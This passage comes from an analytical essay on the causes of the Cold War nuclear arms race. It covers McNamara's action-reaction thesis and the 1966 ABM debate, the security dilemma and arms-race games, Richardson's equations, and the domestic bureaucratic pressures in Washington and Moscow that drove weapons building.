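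A side that plans to preempt needs enough weapons to hit the enemy's missiles and bases, so, as with American counterforce, the number required has no fixed limit. Launch on warning should reduce the need for spare weapons, since missiles launched in time cannot be destroyed in their silos, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. The Soviet arsenal kept growing under both approaches. The interviewees explained that their leaders wanted more ICBMs than the United States had because they believed Washington was trying to keep its lead. The leaders preferred large land-based missiles because these were cheaper than the alternatives and because Soviet geography made submarines hard to deploy.

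Soviet officers considered answering a small American nuclear strike in proportion, but they doubted that the fighting would stay limited for long. Their models of a war in Central Europe showed that exploding a fifth of the nuclear weapons deployed there would make military operations impossible. Schlesinger told the BDM researchers that this pessimism made the American options for limited strikes a better deterrent, because Moscow expected even a small strike to lead to all-out war.

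The interviews have obvious weaknesses, since the men were recalling events from years before and had reason to present Soviet policy as defensive. Official Soviet doctrine still held that victory was possible, and in the 1970s the Harvard historian Richard Pipes took such statements as evidence that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. But a general who attended a command exercise in 1972 remembered Brezhnev and his colleagues hearing that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry, losses well above McNamara's standard. The general also recalled that Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to press a button for a practice launch, and that he asked Grechko whether this was definitely an exercise.

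## The view that each side armed because the other did

In December 1962 McNamara told Kennedy that he would take any reasonable estimate of the nuclear forces the country needed and buy twice as much, because he could not risk having too few. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) contrasts that conversation with his speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. By then he thought this kind of caution was feeding the arms race. Whatever the two governments intended, he said, a build-up by one would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side." He called this the action-reaction phenomenon. (In the same speech he announced a limited missile defense, largely because of political pressure at home.)

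The action-reaction thesis holds that each side's build-up was mainly a response to the other's. On this view, the race can continue even if neither government wants war, or even superiority. The thesis also suggests a way to end the race, since if one country holds back, its rival may too. Opponents, such as the National Institute for Public Policy in *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021), complain that popular writers accept the thesis without looking closely at the history.

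### The argument of December 1966

McNamara developed his argument during a dispute over missile defense. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires missiles to destroy incoming warheads. The Soviet Union was building one around Moscow, and the United States had been developing its own, called Nike-X. The Joint Chiefs wanted to start by protecting 25 American cities, at a cost of about $10 billion. On December 6, 1966, they and McNamara put their cases to President Johnson in Austin, Texas.

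According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966*, McNamara started from the war a cautious Soviet planner would prepare for, in which the United States struck first and the Soviet Union retaliated with whatever it had left. Without an American ABM system, the retaliation would kill about 80 million Americans. If the United States built the $10 billion system and the Soviet Union did not respond, the same war would kill 70 million Soviet citizens but only 15 million Americans.

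McNamara thought no Soviet government could accept that. Its security depended on being able to retaliate, so it would add missiles until it could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to enlarge both its ABM system and its offensive forces. He predicted two decades of escalation that would cost each side $30 to $40 billion and leave neither safer.

McNamara gave Johnson fuller figures in a draft memorandum. They cover American deaths from blast and fallout in an all-out war in 1976.

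| American deaths, in millions | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No ABM system | 100 | 80 |
| 25 cities defended, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
| 25 cities defended, Soviet Union adds 200 mobile missiles | 90 | 75 |
| 50 cities defended, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| 50 cities defended, Soviet Union adds 650 mobile missiles | 75 | 70 |

By these figures, an ABM system would still save some lives after a Soviet response. The 50-city version, at nearly $20 billion, would save 25 million people if the Soviet Union struck first. But McNamara wrote that the system would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense." He expected the real cost to approach $40 billion because undefended cities would demand protection too. He also warned that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack would change the totals greatly.

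President Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union did not react to an American ABM system. McNamara said it would, but he found it "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that nobody could predict the Soviet reaction with confidence. He thought an ABM system might save 30 to 50 million lives and would strengthen deterrence whatever Moscow did, because Soviet planners could no longer be sure an attack would work. The Army's chief of staff, General Harold Johnson, added that there were limits to what the Soviet Union could do in response. McNamara answered that both an Air Force study and a national intelligence estimate had concluded that it would have to react.

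McNamara's own cost estimates partly supported the generals. If Soviet leaders thought that being able to kill 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they could offset every four dollars of American defense with one dollar of new missiles. If they thought they needed to be able to kill 44 million, they would have to match American spending dollar for dollar. For 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar, and they had the smaller economy. McNamara still believed that they would pay for a full response, restoring their ability to kill around 80 million, though this would probably have cost them more than the defense cost the United States.

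### Reacting to weapons that might exist

McNamara's best evidence was the recent American buildup. The Soviet ABM system around Moscow was small, with 96 launchers expected by about 1971. A second Soviet system, which American analysts called Tallinn, was spreading across the northwest of the country. The analysts disagreed about whether it was meant to shoot down missiles or bombers, and it turned out to be an anti-aircraft system. McNamara had sped up the Poseidon submarine missile and ordered the three-warhead Minuteman III as a hedge, in case the Soviet Union built a full national defense and put multiple warheads on its own missiles.

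In Austin, McNamara admitted that the United States had overreacted. General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, pointed out that the Soviet defenses had at least forced the United States to spend heavily on getting past them, which implied that provoking a reaction could be worth the money.

Overreaction was hard to avoid because weapons took so long to develop. McNamara thought the United States could count on no more than two years between the first signs of a Soviet multiple-warhead program and its deployment. Planners who waited for proof might be too late, so they prepared for what the other side could have several years later. The weapons built as a precaution were real, and the other side's planners then had to take them into account. McNamara allowed for this in his speech by including "realistically potential actions" among the things that set off a reaction.

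George Rathjens, an MIT scientist who had served on Pentagon advisory panels, focused on this uncertainty. In "The Dynamics of the Arms Race" (*Scientific American*, 1969), he wrote that the race could not slow until each side knew more about the other's forces and intentions. Herbert York, the former Pentagon research director, put more of the blame on his own country. He argued in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) that American decisions had set the pace for most steps in the race, because the United States was richer and had often started first.

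Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official under Johnson and later President Carter's chief arms negotiator, concluded from this view that the United States should hold back first and see whether the Soviet Union followed. Many officials wanted new weapons as bargaining chips to trade away in arms talks. Warnke expected such weapons to produce "only a comparable response from the other side", leaving both countries with more weapons.

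However, if exaggerated reactions and reactions to imagined weapons count, almost any weapons purchase can be called a reaction to something. Wohlstetter called the thesis a "portentous tautology" in 1974. To be more than a tautology, it has to predict what each side would do if the other stopped arming.

In June 1967, when Johnson met Soviet Prime Minister Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara explained to a bemused Kosygin over lunch why missile defenses were dangerous (National Security Archive, 2021). According to Gwertzman (1967), in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, Kosygin showed no interest in the argument and said his country saw nothing provocative in building an ABM system.

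His answer is evidence against the idea that both governments reasoned as McNamara did. It is weaker evidence about whether the Soviet Union would have responded to an American system, because a government can think its own defenses harmless and still be alarmed by its rival's.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that what one state does to make itself safer tends to make others less safe. No world government can protect states from each other, so each has to provide for its own defense, and its neighbors cannot be sure that it will use its weapons only to defend itself.

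Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defense. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the weapons apart, because even a peaceful state then has reason to arm quickly and perhaps to strike first. When defense has the advantage and the weapons are easy to tell apart, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

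Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction between attack and defense. If both sides rely on retaliation to prevent war, a system that protects cities weakens the other side's deterrent, even though it cannot hurt anyone by itself. A system that protects missile silos makes retaliation more certain and threatens the other side much less. McNamara opposed an ABM system for American cities but was willing to consider one for the Minuteman silos. Early submarine missiles were also relatively reassuring because they were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos.

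Jervis had already described two opposite ways a rivalry can go wrong in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states mainly want security, but each takes the other's precautions as a sign of hostility and adds weapons of its own, which seem to confirm the other's fears. Many people have understood the years before the First World War this way. Charles Glaser argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that this can happen even when both governments act rationally, because the security dilemma gives each good reason for concern.

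In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand. It watches for weakness and takes a concession as a sign that it can safely demand more. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

The two models imply opposite policies. Restraint and reassurance can end a spiral but may encourage an aggressor, while firmness may stop an aggressor but makes a spiral worse. A steady build-up by the rival fits either model, so counting its missiles does not show which one applies. Evidence of the rival's intentions would help, but a government planning to attack has good reason to sound peaceful.

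Both models came up in Austin. When McConnell said that the Soviets understood only force, McNamara agreed, and said this was why the United States had to keep its ability to retaliate at any cost. But he did not think it should try to take away the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. His policy combined a strong deterrent with an effort to avoid a spiral. That combination is possible only if the weapons a country needs to retaliate differ from those that threaten the other side's ability to retaliate.

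### Two games

Strategists often use simple games to show why two countries might arm when both would be better off if neither did. In these games, each country chooses to arm or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one country in two well-known games, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for country A | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt |
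|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| A arms, B holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B arms | 1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, country A does better by arming, no matter what country B does. If B holds back, arming raises A's payoff from 3 to 4, and if B arms, it raises A's payoff from 1 to 2. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Trust does not solve the problem, since a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by arming.

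The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare for himself. A stag is worth more to each hunter than a hare, so nobody has a reason to leave unless he thinks someone else will. In an arms race of this kind, each country prefers mutual restraint to an advantage over the other, and arms only because it fears the other will.

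How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on how bad it would be to be caught unprepared. If the rankings serve as scores and p is the chance that B holds back, A expects 4p + (1 − p) from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from arming. Holding back is better when p is more than one-half. If being caught unprepared is a catastrophe that scores −10 instead of 1, p has to be more than about 0.92, so a peaceful government could be 90 percent sure that its rival would hold back and still arm.

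Missiles hidden at sea reduced this problem, because the United States could still retaliate if it misjudged Soviet intentions. Inspection and satellite photographs also helped, because a government that expects to detect cheating early has less to fear from limiting its own weapons.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, restraint requires not only reassurance but also less to gain from cheating, usually because the two sides will face the same choice again and each can respond to a violation. Jervis's conditions for cooperation include small gains from exploiting the other side, small losses from being exploited, and heavy losses when neither side cooperates. An agreement meets some of these conditions if each side can monitor it and withdraw if the other cheats.

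McNamara's argument about missile defense combines features of both games. He conceded that the United States would gain from an ABM system if the Soviet Union did nothing, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But he was sure the Soviets would respond, which left only a choice between a race and no race. The Joint Chiefs ranked the outcomes differently. They wanted Nike-X partly to preserve a "favorable nuclear balance", so they valued mutual restraint less than McNamara did. Which game fits the United States therefore depends on whose preferences determined its policy.

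### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, had put the action-reaction idea into mathematics long before the nuclear age. He began the work while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War and published an early version in 1919. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

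dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, the tendency of a country's own arms burden to slow further growth. The constants g and h represent grievances, meaning hostility or ambition that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

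The race can come to rest only where both rates of change are zero. Solving the equations for that point gives:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If all the constants are positive, the two countries settle at these levels when fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl). If kl is greater than ab, each increase provokes a larger one and arms grow without limit.

In a simple example, both countries have the same reaction rate k, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. Both levels then settle at 10 / (1 − k), provided k is less than 1.

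| Reaction rate of both countries | Level at which each settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 1 | None: starting level, both grow steadily |
| More than 1 | None: both grow faster and faster |

The grievances are the same in every row, so the difference between 10 and 1,000 comes entirely from the reaction rate. A stable race and a runaway one can also look alike for years. If both countries start with no arms and time is measured in years, each reaches an arms level of 18 after two years with a reaction rate of 0.9, and 22 with a rate of 1.1. After twenty years, the levels are 86 and 639.

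The example also shows what Warnke hoped for. If both reaction rates are 1.1 and one country lowers its own to 0.5, the product kl falls from 1.21 to 0.55. The runaway race becomes stable, and the two countries settle at about 33 and 47. The more restrained country ends up with fewer arms than the other, but both have far fewer than they would have otherwise.

This works only if the other country is reacting to its rival. If l is zero, the second country's arms depend on its own grievances and fatigue, not on what its rival does. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, came close to this view of the Soviet Union when he said that it built up whether the United States built up or slowed down.

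### What the equations leave out

The most obvious objection to Richardson's equations is that leaders make choices. Richardson knew this and called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think." Johnson and McNamara, however, argued about the Soviet response before buying anything. Later theorists tried to include these choices in their models. Michael Intriligator showed in 1975 that planners who calculate what they need for a nuclear war can end up following equations much like Richardson's. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, two states choose how much to arm while expecting the other to do the same. They may build up until neither can gain by attacking, or fight at the start because reaching that point would cost too much.

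Another difficulty is that no country can spend more than it has. The fatigue terms account for this only partly, because in an unstable race they remain smaller than the reaction terms. Economists usually add national income to the equations to address this. The runaway case can also be read as describing only a few years of a race, which money or politics will eventually stop.

Technology is harder to fit into the model. A single number for each country's arms cannot distinguish a larger bomber from a more accurate missile, and a count of American ICBM launchers would have missed the introduction of multiple warheads. Defenders of the model answer that x and y can stand for different things, such as one side's warheads and the other's interceptors. New technology can also make each additional weapon more useful than the last. Smith cites a 1999 paper by Dagobert Brito and Intriligator arguing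 that this violates one of Richardson's basic assumptions. The race may then settle at one of several levels, and an arms control agreement might move both countries from a high level to a low one.

These replies make the model more realistic but also harder to refute. Smith points out that the fatigue term could stand for economic exhaustion, the speed at which a country reaches the force it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case. A researcher who can choose the measure, the period and the extra variables may eventually find a version that fits. Most surveys of the statistical tests find little support for stable equations of this type.

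Richardson thought the rapid growth in military spending by Europe's two alliances between 1908 and 1914 supported his model. But spending can rise just as quickly on both sides without either country reacting to the other, if each country's arms industry and armed services push for more.

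## The view that pressure inside each country drove the race

Another explanation is that pressure inside each country drove the arms race. Generals, weapons designers, factory managers and politicians all had their own reasons to want more weapons, and they cited the rival's forces to justify them. Political scientists call this approach bureaucratic politics. They treat a government's decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, each of whom may sincerely believe that the country needs what his own organization offers.

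In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower warned against the influence of a "military-industrial complex", the armed forces and the companies that supplied them. If such pressures drove the race, there should be weapons that no military plan called for, several weapons built for the same job, and factories that kept producing regardless of what the rival did. There is good evidence for much of this, and the most striking evidence comes from the Soviet Union.

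### Two services, one mission

The American armed services competed for money and missions. Late in 1956 the defense secretary barred the Army from operating missiles with ranges above 200 miles, which left missile defense as one of its few ways into strategic weapons. On November 20, 1957, less than two months after Sputnik, the *New York Times* reported that the Army's chief of staff, Maxwell Taylor, wanted to turn the Army's anti-aircraft missiles into an ABM system. He thought it would take three years and cost nearly $7 billion. The next day the paper reported that the Air Force had sent the Joint Chiefs a position paper casting doubt on the Army's plan. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that within days the Air Force announced its own ABM system.

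Such rivalry multiplied projects, but it also produced well-informed critics. Eisenhower and Kennedy both declined to deploy the Army's system, and Navy officers were among the sharpest critics of the Air Force's war plan. This check had weakened by 1966, when the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended an ABM system. A defense secretary finds it much harder to refuse a request when no general will speak against it.

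### Designers with something to sell

Herbert York, who joined the Manhattan Project at 21, became the first director of the Livermore laboratory in California in 1952. The government set up Livermore as a second design center to compete with Los Alamos. In a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, York called the laboratory "one of the consequences of the Korean War." Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York* dates his change of heart about nuclear weapons to his later years at the Pentagon. He had come to know Eisenhower's science advisers, and he was reacting against the views of Edward Teller, his colleague at Livermore.

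York's *Race to Oblivion* (1970) opens with Eisenhower's farewell warning and applies it to people York called "hard sell technologists." After Sputnik, he wrote, they came to Washington with alarming accounts of what the Soviet Union might be building and proposed an expensive machine to counter each threat. One example was a nuclear-powered bomber, on which the government spent about fifteen years and $1 billion. In 1958 its supporters seized on a press report that the Soviet Union was already test-flying one. The report was false, and Kennedy canceled the American project in 1961.

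York included himself in this criticism. He was one of the scientists who chose a yield of one megaton for the warhead of the Atlas missile. They picked that figure because a million is a round number, not because of any study of targets. The yield determined the weight of the warhead, which largely determined the size of the rocket, so York traced the missile's dimensions to people counting in tens because they have ten fingers.

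Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in *A perilous sense of security* that American fears, combined with technical and economic strength, had made the country "a leading force in the arms race." He was also critical of his own profession, and thought each generation of military technologists had to learn for itself that new weapons would not make a nuclear war winnable.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which draws on interviews with many of the engineers, the University of Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that improvements in missile guidance depended on organizations that wanted accuracy and paid for it. He was testing the idea, easily drawn from such accounts, that the technology had a momentum of its own. That idea looks most plausible for missile guidance because American missiles grew steadily more accurate for thirty years.

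MacKenzie compares missiles with airliners, which used closely related instruments. Airlines accepted a navigation system that drifted by about a nautical mile for each hour of flight, so manufacturers worked on making it cheaper and more reliable, and its accuracy leveled off. The U.S. Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos and kept paying for better guidance, while the Navy designed Polaris mainly to retaliate against cities, for which modest accuracy was enough. The Navy committed itself to a silo-destroying missile only with Trident II, which entered service in 1990. MacKenzie also points out that engineers who expected accuracy to keep improving organized their work and budgets to make it improve, which sustained the trend.

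His finding means that a government could have stopped the improvement in accuracy by ceasing to fund it. But the cause still lay partly outside the United States, because the Air Force wanted accuracy to hit Soviet silos as well as to help its budget and standing.

### McNamara announces a system he opposed

In September 1967, nine months after arguing against an ABM system in front of President Johnson, McNamara announced in San Francisco that the United States would build one. Morton Halperin, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, later tried to explain this in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972). He wrote that McNamara spent the first fourteen pages of the speech explaining that neither country had gained any security from the arms race before turning to the system he was there to announce.

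Halperin's answer, which Arms Control Wonk (2009) summarizes, is that McNamara would not take his opposition as far as openly breaking with President Johnson. Johnson faced unanimous Joint Chiefs and a Congress in which the ABM was becoming a symbol of being serious about defense. A small system aimed at China gave supporters something without committing the country to the large system against the Soviet Union that McNamara feared most. McNamara warned in the speech that there would be pressure to expand the small system.

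Early in 1967 Johnson met all the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors, seven men including York. According to York, none of them recommended a defense of American cities against a Soviet attack.

The government now justified the same weapon by the threat from China, but this was a weak reason too, and Johnson's own staff knew it. By August 2 McNamara had drafted the speech, and Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, reported on it to the president. Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, observed that China talked aggressively but had behaved cautiously in one crisis after another, and that American retaliatory power would very probably deter it. He saw "no reason for panic." He also passed on McNamara's view that unresolved development problems made it unwise to place the first production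 orders before December.

Officials had trouble settling even the system's purpose. In San Francisco, McNamara presented protection for Minuteman silos as an additional benefit. Less than two weeks later, he wrote in *Life* magazine that the government would definitely build it. After meeting NATO allies in Europe, he said that nobody had decided.

Industry probably mattered less to this decision than Eisenhower's phrase suggests. Halperin thought contractors did little more than supply arguments to officials who already favored the system and help rally support in Congress. The main contractor, the telephone company AT&T, depended less on military work than most. It wanted the contract largely because its role in air and missile defense helped it fend off an antitrust suit that would have broken up the company. *Time*'s *The Missing Card* reported that one prominent defense executive, Simon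 Ramo of TRW, publicly warned that the system might cost $4 billion more than estimated and that an enemy could get around it by smuggling bombs into the country.

Halperin's account is an insider's, and he acknowledges that he guessed at some people's motives from the positions they took. He also relies heavily on a study by Edward Jayne that was based on interviews with Halperin and others. The Rostow memorandum is useful because it was written before the announcement and doesn't draw on either man's work.

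### The fear of looking weak

The timing of the ABM decision suggests that Johnson also had the 1968 election in mind. Time's *The ABM* judged that he had acted at least as much for domestic political reasons as for international ones, and repeated a joke then circulating that the system would protect him more from American Republicans than from Chinese Communists. The French strategist Pierre Gallois, a retired general, called it "a sop to the U.S. hawks."

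Johnson had reason to worry, because Kennedy had attacked the Republicans over the supposed missile gap in 1960 and won. In office Kennedy learned that the gap did not exist, but a president who had campaigned on it could not easily ask for a small missile force. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), White House aides persuaded Kennedy that 450 Minuteman missiles would do as well as the 950 McNamara was requesting. McNamara agreed, but told Kennedy that 950 was the fewest he could take to Congress without coming under fierce attack. Halberstam heard the story secondhand and it may be embellished, but it fits the conclusion of McNamara's own analysts that the case for any particular number of Minutemen was loose.

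### Who was in the room

Secrecy strengthened all these pressures by reducing the number of people who could object. Hardly anyone outside the government knew that Truman's advisers were debating the hydrogen bomb. In 1967 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose job was to look for ways to limit weapons, took no part in the senior discussions that led to McNamara's speech. Halperin cites a complaint by Herbert Scoville, one of the agency's assistant directors at the time, and adds that the State Department and the president's science advisers did not play a major role either.

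Soviet secrecy went much further, and the only people who knew enough to question a program usually worked for the organization producing it. Vladimir Rubanov, a former official of the aviation ministry, said that anything with a possible military use became a state secret, and that the arms industries used the rule to keep control of technology. When Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party department that supervised the arms industry, brought evidence of waste to his superiors, they told him it was not his concern.

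### "Double it and buy it"

According to a transcript published by Arms Control Wonk, estimates of the forces the United States needed were uncertain, and in December 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy to take the requirement "and double it and buy it." Kennedy asked whether that would deter. McNamara replied that deterrence was the main purpose, but that the extra weapons would also give Americans confidence in their own deterrent.

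Nobody in Washington knew exactly what the Soviet Union would build, but the doubling came from how American officials responded to that uncertainty. An official who buys too few missiles may be responsible for a catastrophe, while one who buys too many only wastes money, and usually nobody can prove it. Officials also tend to add safety margins to figures that already include someone else's. McNamara's *Long Road to Reykjavik* describes one such margin. American planners saw an ABM system going up around Moscow and assumed that it would spread to the whole country, since defending only one city seemed odd. McNamara called the assumption reasonable "but perhaps incorrect."

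Soviet planners did the same. Kataev said that intelligence estimates always leaned toward the largest possible threat by the time leaders saw them, and that the government planned its response accordingly. Sergei Blagovolin, an economist in Moscow, gave an example in the interview volume of the BDM study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Around 1971 he worked on an estimate that the United States could be producing 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of mobilizing. Officials used it through the 1970s and 1980s to justify Soviet weapons programs.

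CIA's *The Soviet Weapons Industry* counts just over 50,000 tanks and 270 submarines delivered to the Soviet forces in about two decades from 1965, and calls that output unequaled anywhere. Blagovolin's project estimated that the United States could build as many tanks in one year. When Blagovolin reexamined the question in the 1980s, he concluded that the Soviet Union had helped create its own enemies by building weapons on such a scale.

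### "How will I feed the working class?"

The Soviet Union had no private contractors or contested elections, but interviews with its former officials suggest that industry usually prevailed over the military. Western analysts had assumed that the military was the senior partner and industry its supplier, according to *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995). John Hines wrote this doctoral thesis using interviews from the BDM study, of which he was the senior author.

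Kataev described visits to Dmitri Ustinov, who oversaw the arms industry for the party and became defense minister in 1976. The director of a large missile plant would ask him to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov would ask what he was supposed to do with them, and the director would answer, "But if you don't, how will I feed the working class?" Ustinov took the missiles. According to Kataev, stocks of some submarine missiles reached as much as eight times a standard load, when one and a half times would have been enough. An analyst from the Strategic Rocket Forces' institute wrote in 1991 that a 1979 study had found ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces on alert needed, including some that factories had delivered without an order.

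Design bureaus also competed with each other, in what Kataev called an internal arms race. Each had its own factories and patrons, and when two of them produced missiles for the same mission, the government tended to build both. At one point it fielded as many as twelve types of ICBM. A. S. Kalashnikov, a senior missile tester, repeatedly proposed cutting the number to two or three, but he was always asked what would happen to the workers if one of the big bureaus closed.

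In July 1969 Brezhnev called fifty or sixty officials, officers and designers to a meeting near Yalta to choose between two new missiles. Vladimir Chelomei's carried six warheads, while Mikhail Yangel's carried four but was more likely to survive an attack and be usable in retaliation. Defense Minister Grechko wanted Chelomei's and Ustinov wanted Yangel's. During a break a general complained to Brezhnev, "since when have the industrialists begun to dictate to us in the military". Brezhnev did not want to quarrel with Grechko or Ustinov, who were both his friends, and the Soviet Union built both missiles, which became the SS-19 and the SS-17. Grechko tried to delay even that compromise. When an official arrived at his country house with the papers to sign, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for hours.

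Hines traces industry's power partly to Brezhnev, who had risen through the defense industry and disliked making enemies. A reorganization that began in 1965 created eight to ten arms ministries, each formally equal to the Ministry of Defense. Ustinov's appointment as defense minister in 1976 strengthened them further, and one senior officer said the armed forces felt they "had been taken over by the enemy." That year the office that ordered weapons moved out of the General Staff, the military's central planning body. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, believed that the military should decide how many weapons of each type to buy, while Ustinov thought the party and industry should decide. One of Ogarkov's subordinates recalled that by 1982 the two men could barely work together and Ustinov did much of his business through Ogarkov's deputy.

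The managers of these factories were less keen on new technology and preferred to keep making existing designs, because a new design interrupted production and might fail. Hines concludes that domestic pressures mainly determined how many weapons the Soviet Union built, while improvements in quality were largely attempts to match American improvements.

### Andrew Marshall's doubt

Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the BDM study, ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and Soviet military strength. When he circulated the study in September 1995, he wrote in a memorandum that he was not entirely satisfied with its findings. He did not specify which ones, but Burr and Savranskaya think he doubted that industry had so much influence on the size of Soviet forces.

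There are good reasons for that doubt. Retired generals had an obvious interest in blaming the industrialists for an arms build-up that had helped to ruin the country. Kataev is a better witness in this respect because he worked on industry's side, yet even he said that the army and industry shared an interest in producing more and more powerful weapons. Grechko wanted large numbers of missiles because he hoped to destroy American missiles before they could be launched. At a meeting in 1966, the military favored quantity and an industry scientist objected. A deputy defense minister boasted that the country had been able to afford 72 extra missiles by not strengthening the silos. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the missile industry's main research institute, replied that they could have had many more if they had built them of wood.

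The most vivid evidence also concerns missiles in storage. A missile without a silo or a submarine tube costs money but cannot take part in a first strike, and it may never receive a warhead. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that industry determined how many missiles the Soviet Union built than that industry determined how many were deployed. The two missiles of 1969 are an exception, since both went into silos.

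### Beginnings and cancellations

Domestic pressure explains excess and duplication better than the action-reaction thesis does. The Soviet Union did not need a dozen types of ICBM to counter American weapons, and nothing China did in 1967 required the United States to start building an ABM system that September.

This view explains the start of the race much less well. In 1947 the American weapons laboratories were half empty, and the network of bomb factories did not yet exist. Stalin ordered the Soviet bomb because the United States had one, and there was not yet a Soviet nuclear industry to lobby for it. Livermore came out of the Korean War, as York said. The powerful arms ministries of the Brezhnev years took shape from 1965, when the Soviet Union probably already had around 6,000 warheads. The race had largely created these organizations, which could then prolong and enlarge it.

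Cancellations are also hard to explain on this view. Khrushchev often stopped weapons early in their development, and in 1959 and 1960 he made deep cuts in artillery and surface ships, although both had powerful supporters. A former deputy foreign minister gave the scientist Mstislav Keldysh much of the credit for talking Brezhnev out of a large ABM system to compete with the American one. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, and its total number of warheads began to fall, even though the same armed services, laboratories and contractors were still in place.

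A defender of the domestic explanation can answer that the pressure was always there but leaders differed in their ability to resist it. Khrushchev, unlike Brezhnev, was willing to offend people. This is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on leaders' judgment, including their judgment of how dangerous the enemy was, so the explanation must again include the rival country.

Domestic politics could also work against a weapon. According to the National Security Archive, the American ABM system drew so much criticism at home that the government eventually abandoned it. Opponents took some of their best material from McNamara's San Francisco speech, in which he had admitted that there were only "marginal grounds" for building the system.

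## The view that the build-up was a sound answer to a hostile rival

Many officials and strategists saw the Soviet Union as a dangerous opponent that armed for its own reasons, and they thought the United States was mostly right to arm against it. They disagreed with the implication of both the action-reaction thesis and the domestic explanation that a wiser American government would have built far fewer weapons.

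Paul Nitze, who worked on defense policy for presidents of both parties over four decades, held this view throughout his career. Wohlstetter and the strategist Colin Gray defended it at length, and Harold Brown accepted part of it. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, revived it during a debate about new American weapons. The argument has four steps:

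1. The Soviet Union had aims of its own, and they conflicted with American ones.
2. It built nuclear forces to serve those aims.
3. When the United States held back, the Soviet Union did not.
4. More American restraint would therefore have weakened deterrence and the protection of allies.

### Soviet aims

Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, traced the rivalry to ideology and geography. The Communist Party justified its rule by a doctrine that defined the United States as an enemy. The Soviet Union was also a land power with exposed frontiers, and Gray thought it could not feel secure at home without controlling Eastern Europe, or secure there without influence over Western Europe. He therefore expected it to want as much military power as its rivals let it have. Nitze described Soviet ambitions more bluntly: "The Kremlin leaders do not want war; they want the world." If nuclear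 war came, Soviet planners meant to limit the damage by destroying American weapons and command posts, and Gray thought they had no interest in the American idea of stability through shared vulnerability.

But Gray did not think the Soviet Union planned its weapons as replies to particular American ones. Soviet industry worked to five-year plans, and a new kind of strategic weapon took five to ten years to design and deploy. Under Brezhnev, military spending grew by roughly 4 percent a year, about as fast as the economy. Gray therefore distrusted confident predictions of Soviet reactions. In 1980 the CIA reportedly warned that the Soviet Union might answer the planned American MX missile with well over 20,000 ICBM warheads. Gray objected that this figure came from American strategic logic, not Soviet evidence.

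His own account has the same weakness. He admitted that there was almost no direct evidence of why the Soviet Union built any particular weapon, so he and his opponents both had to infer motives from the weapons themselves. Former Soviet officials later supplied some of this evidence. Inertia is also different from hostility. If factories kept producing missiles because the plan required it, that would explain why American restraint had no effect, but it would be poor evidence of a drive for domination. Gray recognized this and warned against assuming that the Soviet Union was deliberately seeking superiority.

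He also conceded that a large jump in American military spending would eventually raise Soviet spending. By his own account, the United States had made such jumps after the invasion of South Korea and during the missile-gap scare.

### Forecasts that were too low

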